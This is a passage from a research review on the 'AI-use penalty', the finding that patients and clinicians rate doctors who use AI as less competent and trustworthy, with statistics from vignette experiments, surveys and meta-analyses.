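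Expert reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, but the tool did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) was also consistent with no effect.

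The Kenyan officers were more inclined to ignore the software than to follow its advice. The reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 of its most serious alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision to follow it or not was unjustified in 71.6%. Since so few of the alerts were bad, most of these decisions must have been failures to act fully on good advice. Unlike the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the officers were treating real patients with familiar diseases and could rely on their own knowledge.

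A trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the assessments from those of doctors who did not.

Some people now argue that the AI is better than the doctor using it. Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on humans working with AI. Working together improved the results when humans were better than the AI, but the pair did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In a September 2026 paper in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla concluded that, for the cognitive work of medicine, care by AI alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care". John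 Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies they relied on were simulations, Littrell reports.

If Emanuel and Khosla are right, patients who fear that Dr Marsh doesn't review the software closely enough should worry more about her overruling it. But the October experiment concerned doctors who use AI and doctors who never do, not care by AI alone. Studies comparing doctors with and without AI have found anything from no clear difference to a moderate improvement with AI, so patients are probably mistaken if they assume that doctors who use it give worse care on average. It is still reasonable to worry about a particular doctor using an unnamed tool, because the average is weak evidence of how well that tool works or how she uses it.

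### Why colleagues mark down AI users too

Clinicians also rate doctors who use AI lower, so patients' limited knowledge of medicine may not fully explain the distrust. Yang, Dai and colleagues surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins in August and September 2024 for *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*. All of them read about a doctor who recommended the same new drug to a patient with diabetes. One version did not mention AI. In the second, the doctor used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, and in the third, only to verify a decision.

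| Average rating | No AI mentioned | AI used to verify | AI as main tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's healthcare experience (1–5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

When doctors used AI only for verification, the penalty on their perceived clinical skill fell by a little over half. Yet the clinicians who rated them considered generative AI slightly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7) and thought a version customised for their institution would be more useful (4.96).

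The distrust can look like prejudice, because the recommendation was identical and the expert judges penalised a colleague for using a tool they considered helpful. Even a doctor who made her own decision and then double-checked it with AI was rated almost a full point lower for skill, although double-checking is normally a virtue. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people who seek advice seem less competent even when the advice improves their decisions.

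The ratings can equally reflect professional caution. Clinicians know how easily a first suggestion shapes later thinking, and Yang and colleagues note that a doctor who consults AI first may find it harder to consider alternatives. Deciding before consulting AI reduces that risk, and the clinicians penalised a doctor less for doing so. They may also have reasoned that a correct decision made with AI is weaker evidence of a doctor's own ability than one made without it. Yang and colleagues call this attributional discounting.

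Giving a doctor less credit for using AI is reasonable when judging the doctor's skill, but patients mainly need good decisions, whether they come from the doctor or the AI. Doubts about skill also don't easily explain why the clinicians expected patients to have a worse experience. To tell whether the clinicians were prejudiced or cautious, the researchers would have had to ask them how often they expected each doctor to make a mistake. The clinicians were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, and their views may have changed since 2024.

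### Two explanations of the penalty

Reis and colleagues explain their October results with the trustworthiness assessment model, which holds that people judge somebody's ability and intentions by visible cues when they can't observe them directly. An advertisement gives readers few cues, so a line about AI strongly affects their impression of the doctor. They may take it to mean that she outsources her clinical judgement. She seems less competent if they conclude that she lacks the expertise to manage alone, and less warm if they conclude that she can't be bothered to think about each patient.

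The other explanation is uniqueness neglect, the belief that AI overlooks what is particular about each person. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may expect a doctor to notice it and software to miss it. Reis, Reis and Kunde suggested this as one reason for their results, and thought people might accept AI advice more readily if they knew it took account of the personal information they had given.

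The smaller penalty for verification in the study by Yang and colleagues fits the idea of outsourced judgement, because a doctor who has already decided hasn't handed over the decision. The idea fits less well with *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026), an experiment with a simulated doctor in a stress-management session. Disagreement with an AI made the doctor seem lazier and less certain, although a doctor who disagrees with the software has evidently not left the thinking to it. Outsourcing also can't explain why people mark down advice from a chatbot alone, since no doctor is involved.

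Uniqueness neglect can explain the reaction to a chatbot, but two findings raise difficulties for it. Reis, Reis and Kunde found that a doctor's involvement did not improve the ratings, even though a doctor who works with AI can supply the personal details that the software misses. Cavalier and colleagues found no reliable difference in the AI label's effect between a possible cancer and a routine refill, although one might expect the label to matter more for the cancer. They say that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

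A simpler explanation for the loss of warmth may be that people attribute some of AI's perceived coldness to the doctor. *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* cites earlier research in which people saw AI as cold and mindless, and saw communication through AI as less warm than human communication. The paper describes the earlier findings on competence as mixed.

Either belief can be a prejudice or a sound inference. It is fair to suspect that a doctor outsources her judgement if she approves whatever the software proposes, but not if she examines its proposals closely. A patient is right to expect AI to overlook her circumstances if the tool never receives her medical history. The October experiment tested neither explanation.

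### Evidence that would separate bias from caution

The most direct test would give people the facts a cautious patient wants and see whether the penalty disappears. Two advertisements could both state that independent reviewers checked 100 of Dr Marsh's diagnoses and found 90 correct, but only one would add that she uses AI. Readers worried only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer either advertisement. Any remaining penalty would have to come from a bias or from another concern that can be reasonable, such as privacy.

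Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used a similar design with doctors in *AI adoption by human experts*. They gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection, and the doctors made decisions before and after seeing a further piece of diagnostic information. The researchers presented this information to some doctors as an AI prediction and to others as the result of a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy in both cases. If doctors give the AI prediction less weight, its accuracy can't be the reason. An experiment with patients could use the same method.

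Researchers could also vary how accurate the AI is and how the doctor uses it. A cautious person should object less to a tool that is right 95% of the time than to one that is right 75% of the time, and less to a doctor who makes up her own mind before consulting it. If people's ratings fell by the same amount regardless of the tool's accuracy and how the doctor used it, the AI label itself would be the likely cause. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) varied the type and timing of the support in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*.

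It would also help to ask participants how many of every 100 software mistakes they expect Dr Marsh to catch. If they guess 30 and doctors in fact catch 70, their distrust would be mistaken but reasonable given what they believed, and learning the correct figure should reduce it. Distrust caused by bias would persist even after they had learned and accepted that figure.

For this comparison, researchers need to know how often doctors in ordinary practice catch mistakes made by the tools they use now. Even the large *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence did not measure this.

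## How large the penalty is, and compared with what

Every figure for the AI-use penalty compares a doctor who uses AI with another doctor. In the October 2026 experiment, the other doctor promised never to use AI. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found smaller effects when the comparison was an advertisement that did not mention AI. The choice of comparison may explain part of the gap between the two results, and it also determines what each result means for a clinic.

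### Silence as the control

Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde ran the earlier experiment in January 2025 and published it that July in *JAMA Network Open* as *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 1,276 US adults through Prolific, with quotas based on census figures. Participants saw invented advertisements for family doctors, like those on social media or billboards. A computer assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups saw advertisements saying that the doctor uses AI for administrative, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, while the fourth group's advertisement did not mention AI.

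Participants used a 5-point scale to rate the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and their own willingness to make an appointment. The table gives the average ratings and, in brackets, Cohen's d for the drop from the version that didn't mention AI.

| Rating (1–5) | AI not mentioned | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 (0.16) | 3.66 (0.22) | 3.58 (0.30) |
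| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 (0.26) | 3.62 (0.30) | 3.61 (0.32) |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 (0.28) | 3.82 (0.22) | 3.72 (0.34) |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 (0.28) | 3.16 (0.40) | 3.15 (0.41) |

All 12 drops were statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes. The drop in competence for administrative AI was the least certain (p = 0.04). The three AI versions did not differ reliably from one another.

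The researchers call these effects relatively small, particularly for administrative AI. Trustworthiness fell by 0.22 to 0.27 points, as it would if about one reader in four rated the doctor one point lower and the rest ignored the statement. Every AI-using doctor still scored above the midpoint of 3 on all four questions.

Small effects may still matter, the researchers argue, because patients' trust in their doctors is closely linked to how they judge the results of treatment. The University of Würzburg's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that small losses of trust can add up as more doctors use AI. That is plausible as long as patients keep comparing these doctors with doctors they believe don't use it, but patients who come to think that all doctors use AI would no longer have a reason to make that comparison.

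### How far apart the two experiments are

The October 2026 effects were larger than those in the earlier experiment. For choosing the doctor for the next appointment, d was 0.56, compared with 0.40 for diagnostic AI and 0.41 for therapeutic AI. For competence, it was 0.47, compared with 0.22 and 0.30. For warmth, it was 0.39. The earlier experiment had no exact equivalent, but its closest measures, trustworthiness and empathy, had effects of 0.22 to 0.34.

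Part of the difference comes from averaging ratings. Participants in the later experiment rated three doctors, while those in the earlier one apparently rated only one. Correcting for this lowers the later experiment's effect on appointments from 0.56 to between 0.46 and 0.52. Chance may account for the rest. The earlier experiment had about 320 people in each group, so its d of 0.40 has a margin of error of about 0.16. Even without the correction, the difference of 0.16 between the two appointment effects has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the true effects could be the same.

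The experiments also differed in ways that no correction can remove. The first used a 5-point scale and the second a 7-point scale, and people may spread their answers differently when they have more options. Each AI advertisement in the first experiment named one purpose, while those in the second named both diagnostics and therapy, which may sound like heavier use. The second set of advertisements also varied the doctor's race, age and gender. The experiments were ten months apart, and in that time doctors' use of AI grew and opinions of it may have changed.

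### Punishing AI use or rewarding its absence

Reis and colleagues chose the "never uses AI" control because they wanted "a precise, unambiguous baseline". Readers of an advertisement that doesn't mention AI make their own assumptions, and some may assume that the doctor uses it anyway. Their ratings would then already include some of the penalty, making the measured gap too small.

This is a good reason if the aim is to compare AI use with its absence. But readers may take a promise never to use AI to mean that the doctor will think about each case herself or keep their records away from technology companies, and give her credit for that. The promise also raises a subject they might not have considered, just as a restaurant that advertises "we never use frozen fish" may attract customers who had no worries about the fish before.

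An experiment with three versions of the advertisement could show how much of the gap lies on each side of silence. Suppose that readers rate Dr Marsh's competence at 5.8 out of 7 when she never uses AI and 5.0 when she does. The same gap of 0.8 could arise in either of these ways:

| Invented result | Never uses AI | AI not mentioned | Uses AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers punish AI use | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
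| Readers reward a promise to avoid AI | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Dr Marsh loses 0.8 points by mentioning her use of AI if the first row is right, and nothing if the second is right. In the second case, the only doctors affected are those who can truthfully promise to avoid AI, and they gain by making that promise.

The comparison with silence is the relevant one for a clinic that already uses AI, because the clinic cannot honestly advertise that it never does. The "never" control is relevant to a patient choosing between two practices that have both stated their policy, and to a clinic that has not yet adopted AI and wonders whether staying without it would attract patients.

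### An experiment with all three versions

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, tested all three versions in June 2024, before either of the advertisement experiments. They asked 1,762 US adults on Prolific to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", a doctor with average experience and expertise in treating their illness. One group read nothing about AI. Another read that Doctor M doesn't use AI, "such as ChatGPT", at all when evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments. A third read that the doctor uses AI moderately for those purposes, and a fourth read that the doctor uses it extensively.

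Participants' intention to seek help from Doctor M, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.63 when the doctor never used AI, 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.34 with moderate use and 0.30 with extensive use. The average for moderate use was 0.29 lower than for no use, but 0.16 lower than when AI was not mentioned. The remaining 0.13, a little under half of the gap, looks like a reward for avoiding AI. With more than 400 people in each group, its margin of error is about 0.03.

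Chen and Cui's main analysis combines the silent group and the "never" group into one control, which hides the difference between them. It gives a standardised regression coefficient of −0.45, equivalent to a d of about 1.0. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a d of about 0.65 for moderate AI use compared with silence, and about 1.2, nearly twice as large, compared with a promise never to use AI.

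If the October 2026 gap for appointments divided in the same proportions, comparing the AI-using doctor with an advertisement that didn't mention AI would have given a d of 0.31 to 0.34 instead of 0.56. That is slightly below the 0.40 that the earlier experiment found for diagnostic AI, so the choice of control could account for the whole difference between the two experiments. This is only a guess, because the descriptions of the doctors were so different.

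The control can't explain why Chen and Cui's effects are so large, because their silent version is similar to the one in the July 2025 article. Both experiments also recruited participants on Prolific and used 5-point scales. Yet willingness to see the doctor fell from 3.0 to 2.4 with moderate AI use in Chen and Cui's experiment, and from 3.6 to 3.2 with diagnostic AI in the other. One likely reason is that Chen and Cui mentioned ChatGPT. They suggest that patients may doubt the judgement of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose tool not designed for clinical use. Their participants also had very little other information about the doctor.

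The split between reward and penalty depends on what readers of the silent version assumed, which Chen and Cui did not measure. If 45% of them took for granted that Doctor M used AI moderately and the rest that he or she did not, the group's average would be 0.50 without any reward for the promise:

0.45 × 0.34 + 0.55 × 0.63 = 0.50

On that reading, the whole gap of 0.29 would be a penalty for AI use, and a comparison with the silent group would miss almost half of it. A share of 45% seems high for the middle of 2024. Even two years later, Healthcare Dive reports, nearly half of the adults in Pew's survey weren't sure whether AI had been used in their own care. Some of the gap may therefore be a real reward. A repeat of the experiment could show how much by asking the silent group, after the ratings, how likely the doctor is to use AI.

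A Chinese experiment also used an explicit promise as its control. In *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 2,790 adults in the summer of 2025 to imagine seeing a family doctor, Dr Zhang, about a persistent headache. In the control version, Dr Zhang promised to rely "solely on personal experience and manual review". Willingness to continue with Dr Zhang averaged 5.94 out of 7 in that version, and 5.24 when a general-purpose AI model only organised the patient's records and Dr Zhang made the decision. The drop is roughly half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

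That is nearly twice the effect of administrative AI on appointments in the US experiment with the silent control (0.28). The promise may have widened the gap, but the country or the sample may have too, since participants recruited one another through their own networks and two-thirds were women. The Chinese study had no silent version, so its data can't show how much of the drop came from the promise.

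### An early result close to zero

Not every experiment has found a penalty. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024) surveyed 398 current and former patients of the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands. They collected the data in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, at a time when few patients had used an AI system that could discuss their symptoms.

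Half of the participants imagined being the parent of a baby in intensive care with possible sepsis. The other half imagined having rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease. In both cases a doctor recommended a treatment, either alone or with the support of an AI system. Participants then rated the doctor's competence, integrity and benevolence on a 7-point scale.

In the arthritis case, the median ratings for competence, integrity and benevolence were all 6.0, with or without AI. In the sepsis case, competence was 5.6 with AI and 5.8 without it, integrity was 6.0 and 6.3, and benevolence was 5.8 in both versions. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the difference in integrity was close (p = 0.06).

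The study was too small to rule out a penalty like the one in the July 2025 article. With about 92 people in each sepsis group, it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.3. The arthritis result is better evidence of a small effect because the medians were identical, but those groups were only slightly larger.

Women in the sepsis case rated the AI-using doctor lower for competence (5.4 against 6.0) and integrity (5.8 against 6.5), but men did not. The difference among women needs confirmation because it is based on 94 people and is one of several comparisons that Zondag and colleagues tested. They also looked at age, education, and trust in health care and technology.

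The Utrecht participants also differed from the American ones in ways that could have made them more accepting. They had been treated at the hospital and volunteered for a panel there, and they read about a specific medical tool with a clear purpose. The Americans read one line in an unknown doctor's advertisement, so they had less reason to trust that doctor.

### Pooled estimates

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), the largest recent meta-analysis of reactions to AI, combines 440 effects from studies of 76,142 people. The average effect is d = −0.21, where a negative value means a worse response to AI. For the 55 effects from health care, the average is −0.19, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), according to the full statistical output, published online as *Descriptive Statistics*.

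These averages are smaller than most of the effects in the doctor experiments, but they mostly reflect a different comparison, between an AI and a human, because four-fifths of the effects averaged concern AI with extensive autonomy. The closest match to a doctor who uses AI is probably AI with limited autonomy, which presumably leaves more of the decision to a person. The average effect for that category is −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

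That near-zero figure should not reassure clinics much. It covers all kinds of products and services, and based on all 440 effects together, a new study's effect would probably fall between −1.20 and 0.78. A new study could therefore find a strong aversion to AI or a clear preference for it without contradicting the average. The studies were also published between 2002 and 2023, so they provide little evidence about reactions to the tools doctors use now.

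The meta-analysis also found that aversion has shrunk, averaging −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. For judgements of competence and performance, it had disappeared (0.02). The doctor experiments of 2025 and 2026 do not fit this trend, since ratings of the doctor's competence fell in both. This may be because participants in most of the older studies judged the AI itself, while those in the doctor experiments judged a person who uses it. People may consider AI capable and still think less of a doctor who needs it, as the clinicians surveyed by Yang and colleagues did.

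Other pooled results are even less relevant. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies in which people preferred AI to humans only when they considered it more capable and the task did not require personal treatment. That helps explain why medicine is a hard case for AI, but it again compares AI with humans, not doctors who use AI with doctors who don't.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* combines four studies in which raters found messages written with AI about one standard deviation more empathetic than doctors' own. This large effect concerns the messages themselves, not the AI label, which lowered satisfaction in the Duke survey. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a comment on a review of such research, notes that none of the reviewed studies measured trust directly.

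### What silence will come to mean

A doctor who says nothing about AI is an unstable control, because what patients infer from the silence depends on what they believe about doctors in general. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, writes that most older adults have "no idea" how common AI has become in doctors' offices. As they find out, more of them will assume that a doctor who doesn't mention AI uses it.

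In the example of Dr Marsh, suppose that readers rate her at 5.0 if they believe she uses AI and 5.8 if they believe she doesn't. If a share p of the readers of a silent advertisement assume that she uses it, her average rating is

5.0 × p + 5.8 × (1 − p)

When only 10% of readers assume that a doctor uses AI, her average rating without mentioning it is 5.72, and mentioning it lowers her rating by 0.72 points. When 90% assume it, the average is 5.08 and the drop is only 0.08. Readers dislike AI just as much in both cases, so a researcher who repeated the July 2025 experiment in a few years and found almost no penalty could mistake a change in assumptions for a change in attitudes. The "never" control doesn't have this problem, which is the best argument for Reis and colleagues' choice of it.

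Some evidence suggests that aversion to AI in medicine does not simply fade as AI spreads. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) reports a national poll by the Ohio State Wexner Medical Center in which 42% of Americans were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Both polls asked about openness in general, so they can't show whether the penalty for a particular doctor grew.

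The penalty could also shrink if patients came to believe that practically all doctors use AI, because saying so would no longer set a doctor apart. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people read Airbnb profiles that humans had written. Labelling a profile as AI-written reduced trust only when readers believed that the set contained both human-written and AI-written profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the online book market as a similar mixed setting, where any title can come under suspicion. Medicine is also mixed at present, since some doctors use AI and others don't.

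Under disclosure rules, patients in Texas who are used to notices about AI might instead conclude that a practice without one doesn't use AI. Research on warning labels for disputed content has found that when only some items carry a label, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, even after the researchers explain how the labelling works. If AI notices have a similar effect, a doctor who uses AI and says nothing would benefit from the notices that other doctors post.

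## Whether the kind of AI use and the wording change the reaction

In most experiments on the AI-use penalty, participants learn that a doctor uses AI but very little about how. In the July 2025 advertisement experiment, ratings did not differ reliably whether the stated purpose was administration, diagnosis or therapy. Even so, people don't seem to react only to the word "AI". In experiments that described a whole consultation, their reactions also depended on whether the software had proposed a diagnosis and when the doctor had looked at it.

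### Marking a scan and naming the disease

In 2025, Schaffernak and colleagues ran two preregistered vignette experiments in Germany about visits to an eye doctor. Each participant imagined being the patient in four consultations: a screening for eye damage from diabetes, an emergency with a detached retina, a check-up for glaucoma (a disease of the optic nerve), and a visit in which the doctor used images of the retina to predict health risks. The doctor was always a stranger, for example a stand-in for their usual one, so that participants would not answer with their own doctor in mind.

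The first experiment had 489 participants in three groups. In one group, the doctor studied the retinal images without AI. In another, the doctor had descriptive support, in which software highlighted features in the images and the doctor interpreted them. In the third, the doctor had diagnostic support, in which the software also suggested a preliminary diagnosis for the doctor to review. The doctor made the final decision in every version.

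| Average rating (1–7), first experiment | No AI | Descriptive AI | Diagnostic AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the medical decisions | 5.28 | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| Trustworthiness of the provider | 5.33 | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| Belief that the provider overlooks the patient's own circumstances | 2.96 | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.55 | 5.62 | 5.42 |

Ratings for descriptive AI did not differ reliably from those for no AI. Diagnostic AI lowered trust in the decisions by 0.28 points and ratings of the provider's trustworthiness by 0.40, compared with no AI. If the groups were about equal in size, these drops correspond to a d of roughly 0.3 and 0.4. The July 2025 experiment found a similar drop in trustworthiness for diagnostic AI (0.30). The new finding is that using AI descriptively on the same images caused no reliable drop.

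Willingness to follow the advice did not differ reliably between the groups, whereas the October 2026 experiment found its largest effect on this measure. The German participants had a concrete reason to follow the advice, because every consultation ended with a worrying result that called for action. People may follow such advice as a precaution, even if they feel uneasy about how the doctor arrived at it. Schaffernak and colleagues think AI might have mattered more if the doctor had said no action was needed. They also warn that most answers were near the top of the scale, which makes differences harder to detect.

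### When the doctor judges first

In their answers to the first experiment's open questions, many participants worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the software. Several wanted the doctor to reach a diagnosis before looking at the software's suggestion, and one did not want doctors to "be primed" by it. The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested this idea.

It had five groups. In one, the doctor again used no AI. In the other four, the doctor used either descriptive or diagnostic support, and either read the software's output together with the images (concurrent use) or assessed the images independently before reading the output (sequential use).

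| Average rating (1–7), second experiment | No AI | Descriptive AI, concurrent | Descriptive AI, sequential | Diagnostic AI, concurrent | Diagnostic AI, sequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the medical decisions | 5.17 | 5.51 | 5.54 | 4.87 | 5.35 |
| Trustworthiness of the provider | 5.28 | 5.51 | 5.51 | 4.86 | 5.36 |
| Belief that the provider overlooks the patient's own circumstances | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.89 | 3.46 | 3.07 |
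| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.54 | 5.89 | 5.84 | 5.38 | 5.67 |

The results show what statisticians call an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on another. Here the disadvantage of diagnostic AI depends on when the doctor reads its output. For trust in the decisions, the gap between descriptive and diagnostic AI is

concurrent: 5.51 − 4.87 = 0.64

sequential: 5.54 − 5.35 = 0.19

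The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, about 0.45 points (p = 0.007). Almost all of it comes from diagnostic AI, which was rated 0.48 points higher when the doctor judged first. Timing made almost no difference to the rating of descriptive AI. The pattern was the same for trustworthiness, but the interaction was just short of significant for willingness to follow the advice (p = 0.07).

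When the doctor judged first, the disadvantage of diagnostic AI was 0.19 points and no longer statistically significant. The margin of error is about 0.2 points, so a small disadvantage could remain. A doctor who judged first and then consulted diagnostic AI scored slightly above one who used no AI (5.35 against 5.17), though that difference could be due to chance. Descriptive AI did reliably better than no AI on trust in the decisions, but the first experiment found no such advantage, so the result needs confirmation.

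In the versions with the sequential routine, the doctor made an independent assessment and told the patient what it was before turning to the software. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". The experiment therefore can't show whether a doctor who judged first but only mentioned it later would earn as much trust.

Another weakness is that the researchers excluded 108 people who could not say whether the doctor had judged first, a question that only the AI groups had to answer. This could have made those groups less comparable with the group without AI, but including everyone who had failed a check left the pattern largely unchanged. The participants' age is a bigger limitation. They were 25 on average, about seven in ten were women, and most combined a job with part-time study, so they were unlike most people with glaucoma.

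### What the order tells a patient

The timing result fits the idea that people penalise a doctor for outsourcing judgement. More specifically, participants also worried that a wrong AI suggestion could lead the doctor towards a wrong diagnosis, as happened with the radiologists who read mammograms. Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on incorrect AI advice when they had to make their own assessment first.

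This is some of the better evidence that the distrust is partly caution. Ratings fell when the software was most likely to mislead the doctor and recovered when the doctor took a precaution. Aversion to the "AI" label alone would not explain that pattern. But the vignettes did not vary the software's accuracy, so we can't tell whether people would have responded sensibly to accuracy too.

When the doctor judged first, people also worried less that a provider using diagnostic AI would overlook their own circumstances (3.07 versus 3.46).

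Two earlier findings seem to conflict with this. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins rated a colleague lower even for using AI only to verify a decision, but they were judging a fellow professional's skill, and the tool was generative AI, not software for reading images. In the workplace experiments by Schilke and Reimann, rewording a disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust. The German vignettes, however, changed how the doctors worked as well as the wording. A clinic that rewrites its notice without changing how its doctors use AI is therefore closer to the workplace experiments and will probably benefit less.

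The sequential routine takes time, and saving time is a major reason to buy the software. Schaffernak and colleagues add that doctors may see a fixed order as a threat to their autonomy or hesitate to tell patients when the software reached a different conclusion.

### When the AI disagrees with the doctor

The German vignettes did not include the software's conclusion. In practice, a doctor who gives a diagnosis before opening the program may then have to tell the patient that the program reached a different one. In an experiment led by Penn State, disagreement with an AI made a simulated doctor seem lazier and the medical advice less certain, according to the university's account, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026).

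The 135 participants, all US adults, had an online session about everyday stress with "Dr Alex", a chatbot that played a human doctor. The researchers used a chatbot because real doctors could hardly have treated everyone the same way. Dr Alex offered a short session of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, and concluded that this therapy suited the patient. An AI assistant called CareBot then gave a second opinion, which either agreed or disagreed with Dr Alex's.

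When CareBot agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. Both this benefit and the harm from disagreement appeared only when participants saw Dr Alex as human-like. Disagreement had an especially strong effect on uncertainty among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Perhaps the doctor looked lazy because participants thought a more thorough doctor would have reached the same conclusion as the software, but that is a guess. The experiment was also small. Even if half the participants saw each verdict, a difference would have had to be at least about half a standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The doctor was a chatbot recommending a talking therapy, and there was no scan or blood test to settle who was right.

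The researchers suggest ways for a doctor to handle a disagreement with an AI. Cheng Chen, the first author, proposes saying that one of the tools has highlighted a few points and offering to explore them together. This may keep the patient calm, but a patient who hears only about "tools" may not realise that an AI disagreed with her doctor. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State suggests explaining why the software might be wrong, for instance because its data come mostly from white, Western people and the patient is not Western. That is more informative, if it is the real reason. The published results do not show whether either wording works.

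Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice may also protect doctors from some blame. Schaffernak and colleagues describe a mock malpractice study in which laypeople judged a doctor for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. Participants were harsher on a doctor who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's advice, than on one who had read it alone and then again with the AI.

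### Surveys on human oversight

Opinion polls also suggest that people want a doctor to stay in charge, though the polls' results depend a good deal on the question. In a Gallup poll from November 2026, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment if a clinician could review and override them. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that patients were more open to this than health care providers assumed.

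Pew's June survey found less favorable views. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and only 30% were comfortable. Gallup seems to have described the more drastic use, in which the AI makes the decision, but it mentioned a clinician who can overrule the AI, which probably explains much of the difference. The polls also differed in other ways, so a proper test would give each wording to a random half of one sample.

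Pew also asked about eight tasks and let people choose between AI alone, AI with a final human review, and no AI. Translating for patients was the most acceptable use, but even there more people preferred AI with human review (52%) than AI alone (26%), and 12% wanted no AI. Deciding insurance claims was the least acceptable, with 46% wanting no AI and 5% willing to leave it to AI alone.

These polls measure what people say they want. It would take an experiment to show whether a doctor who promises to review the AI's work earns more trust than one who doesn't mention it.

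### Which facts about a tool help

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested several such facts at once with 340 US patients recruited from a national registry of research volunteers. Participants imagined that their provider had recommended a smartwatch and phone app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots.

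The researchers wrote short information labels for the device and varied eight elements. Some elements were either present or absent, such as a statement that a health care provider verifies the results. Others had two versions, such as high or low accuracy. In one experiment, participants chose which device in each of 16 pairs of labels they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. In the other, they rated four labels one at a time.

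The table gives the change in the probability of choosing a device, in percentage points, and the odds ratio for trusting the information on the label.

| Element of the label | Trust the device | Use the device | Odds ratio for trusting the label (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory approval, mentioned or not | +19.3 | +13.3 | 1.55 (1.21–1.99) |
| Performance, high or low | +16.6 | +14.9 | 1.45 (1.14–1.85) |
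| Clinician oversight, mentioned or not | +15.5 | +17.9 | 1.60 (1.25–2.05) |
| Benefit over usual care, mentioned or not | +14.1 | +15.6 | 1.35 (1.05–1.73) |
| Data sharing, opt-in or opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 | 1.09 (0.85–1.39) |
| Expert endorsement, mentioned or not | +7.3 | +9.0 | 1.37 (1.07–1.76) |
| Validation, external or internal | +2.8 | +3.6 | 1.01 (0.79–1.29) |
| Safety checks, proactive or reactive | +0.1 | +0.7 | 1.03 (0.80–1.31) |

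An odds ratio of 1.60 means the odds of a more favourable answer were 1.6 times as high with the information as without it. If half the participants would otherwise have agreed that they trusted the label, about 62% would agree if it mentioned oversight. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. When participants rated labels one at a time, information about oversight, approval, performance and benefit also raised trust in the device itself or the intention to use it, with odds ratios between 1.47 and 1.73.

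Expert endorsement helped, but clearly less than approval or oversight when people had to choose between devices. Participants may have thought endorsements are easier to get than approval. They also cared little whether the developer looked for faults proactively or only reacted to them, although this probably matters a lot for patients' safety.

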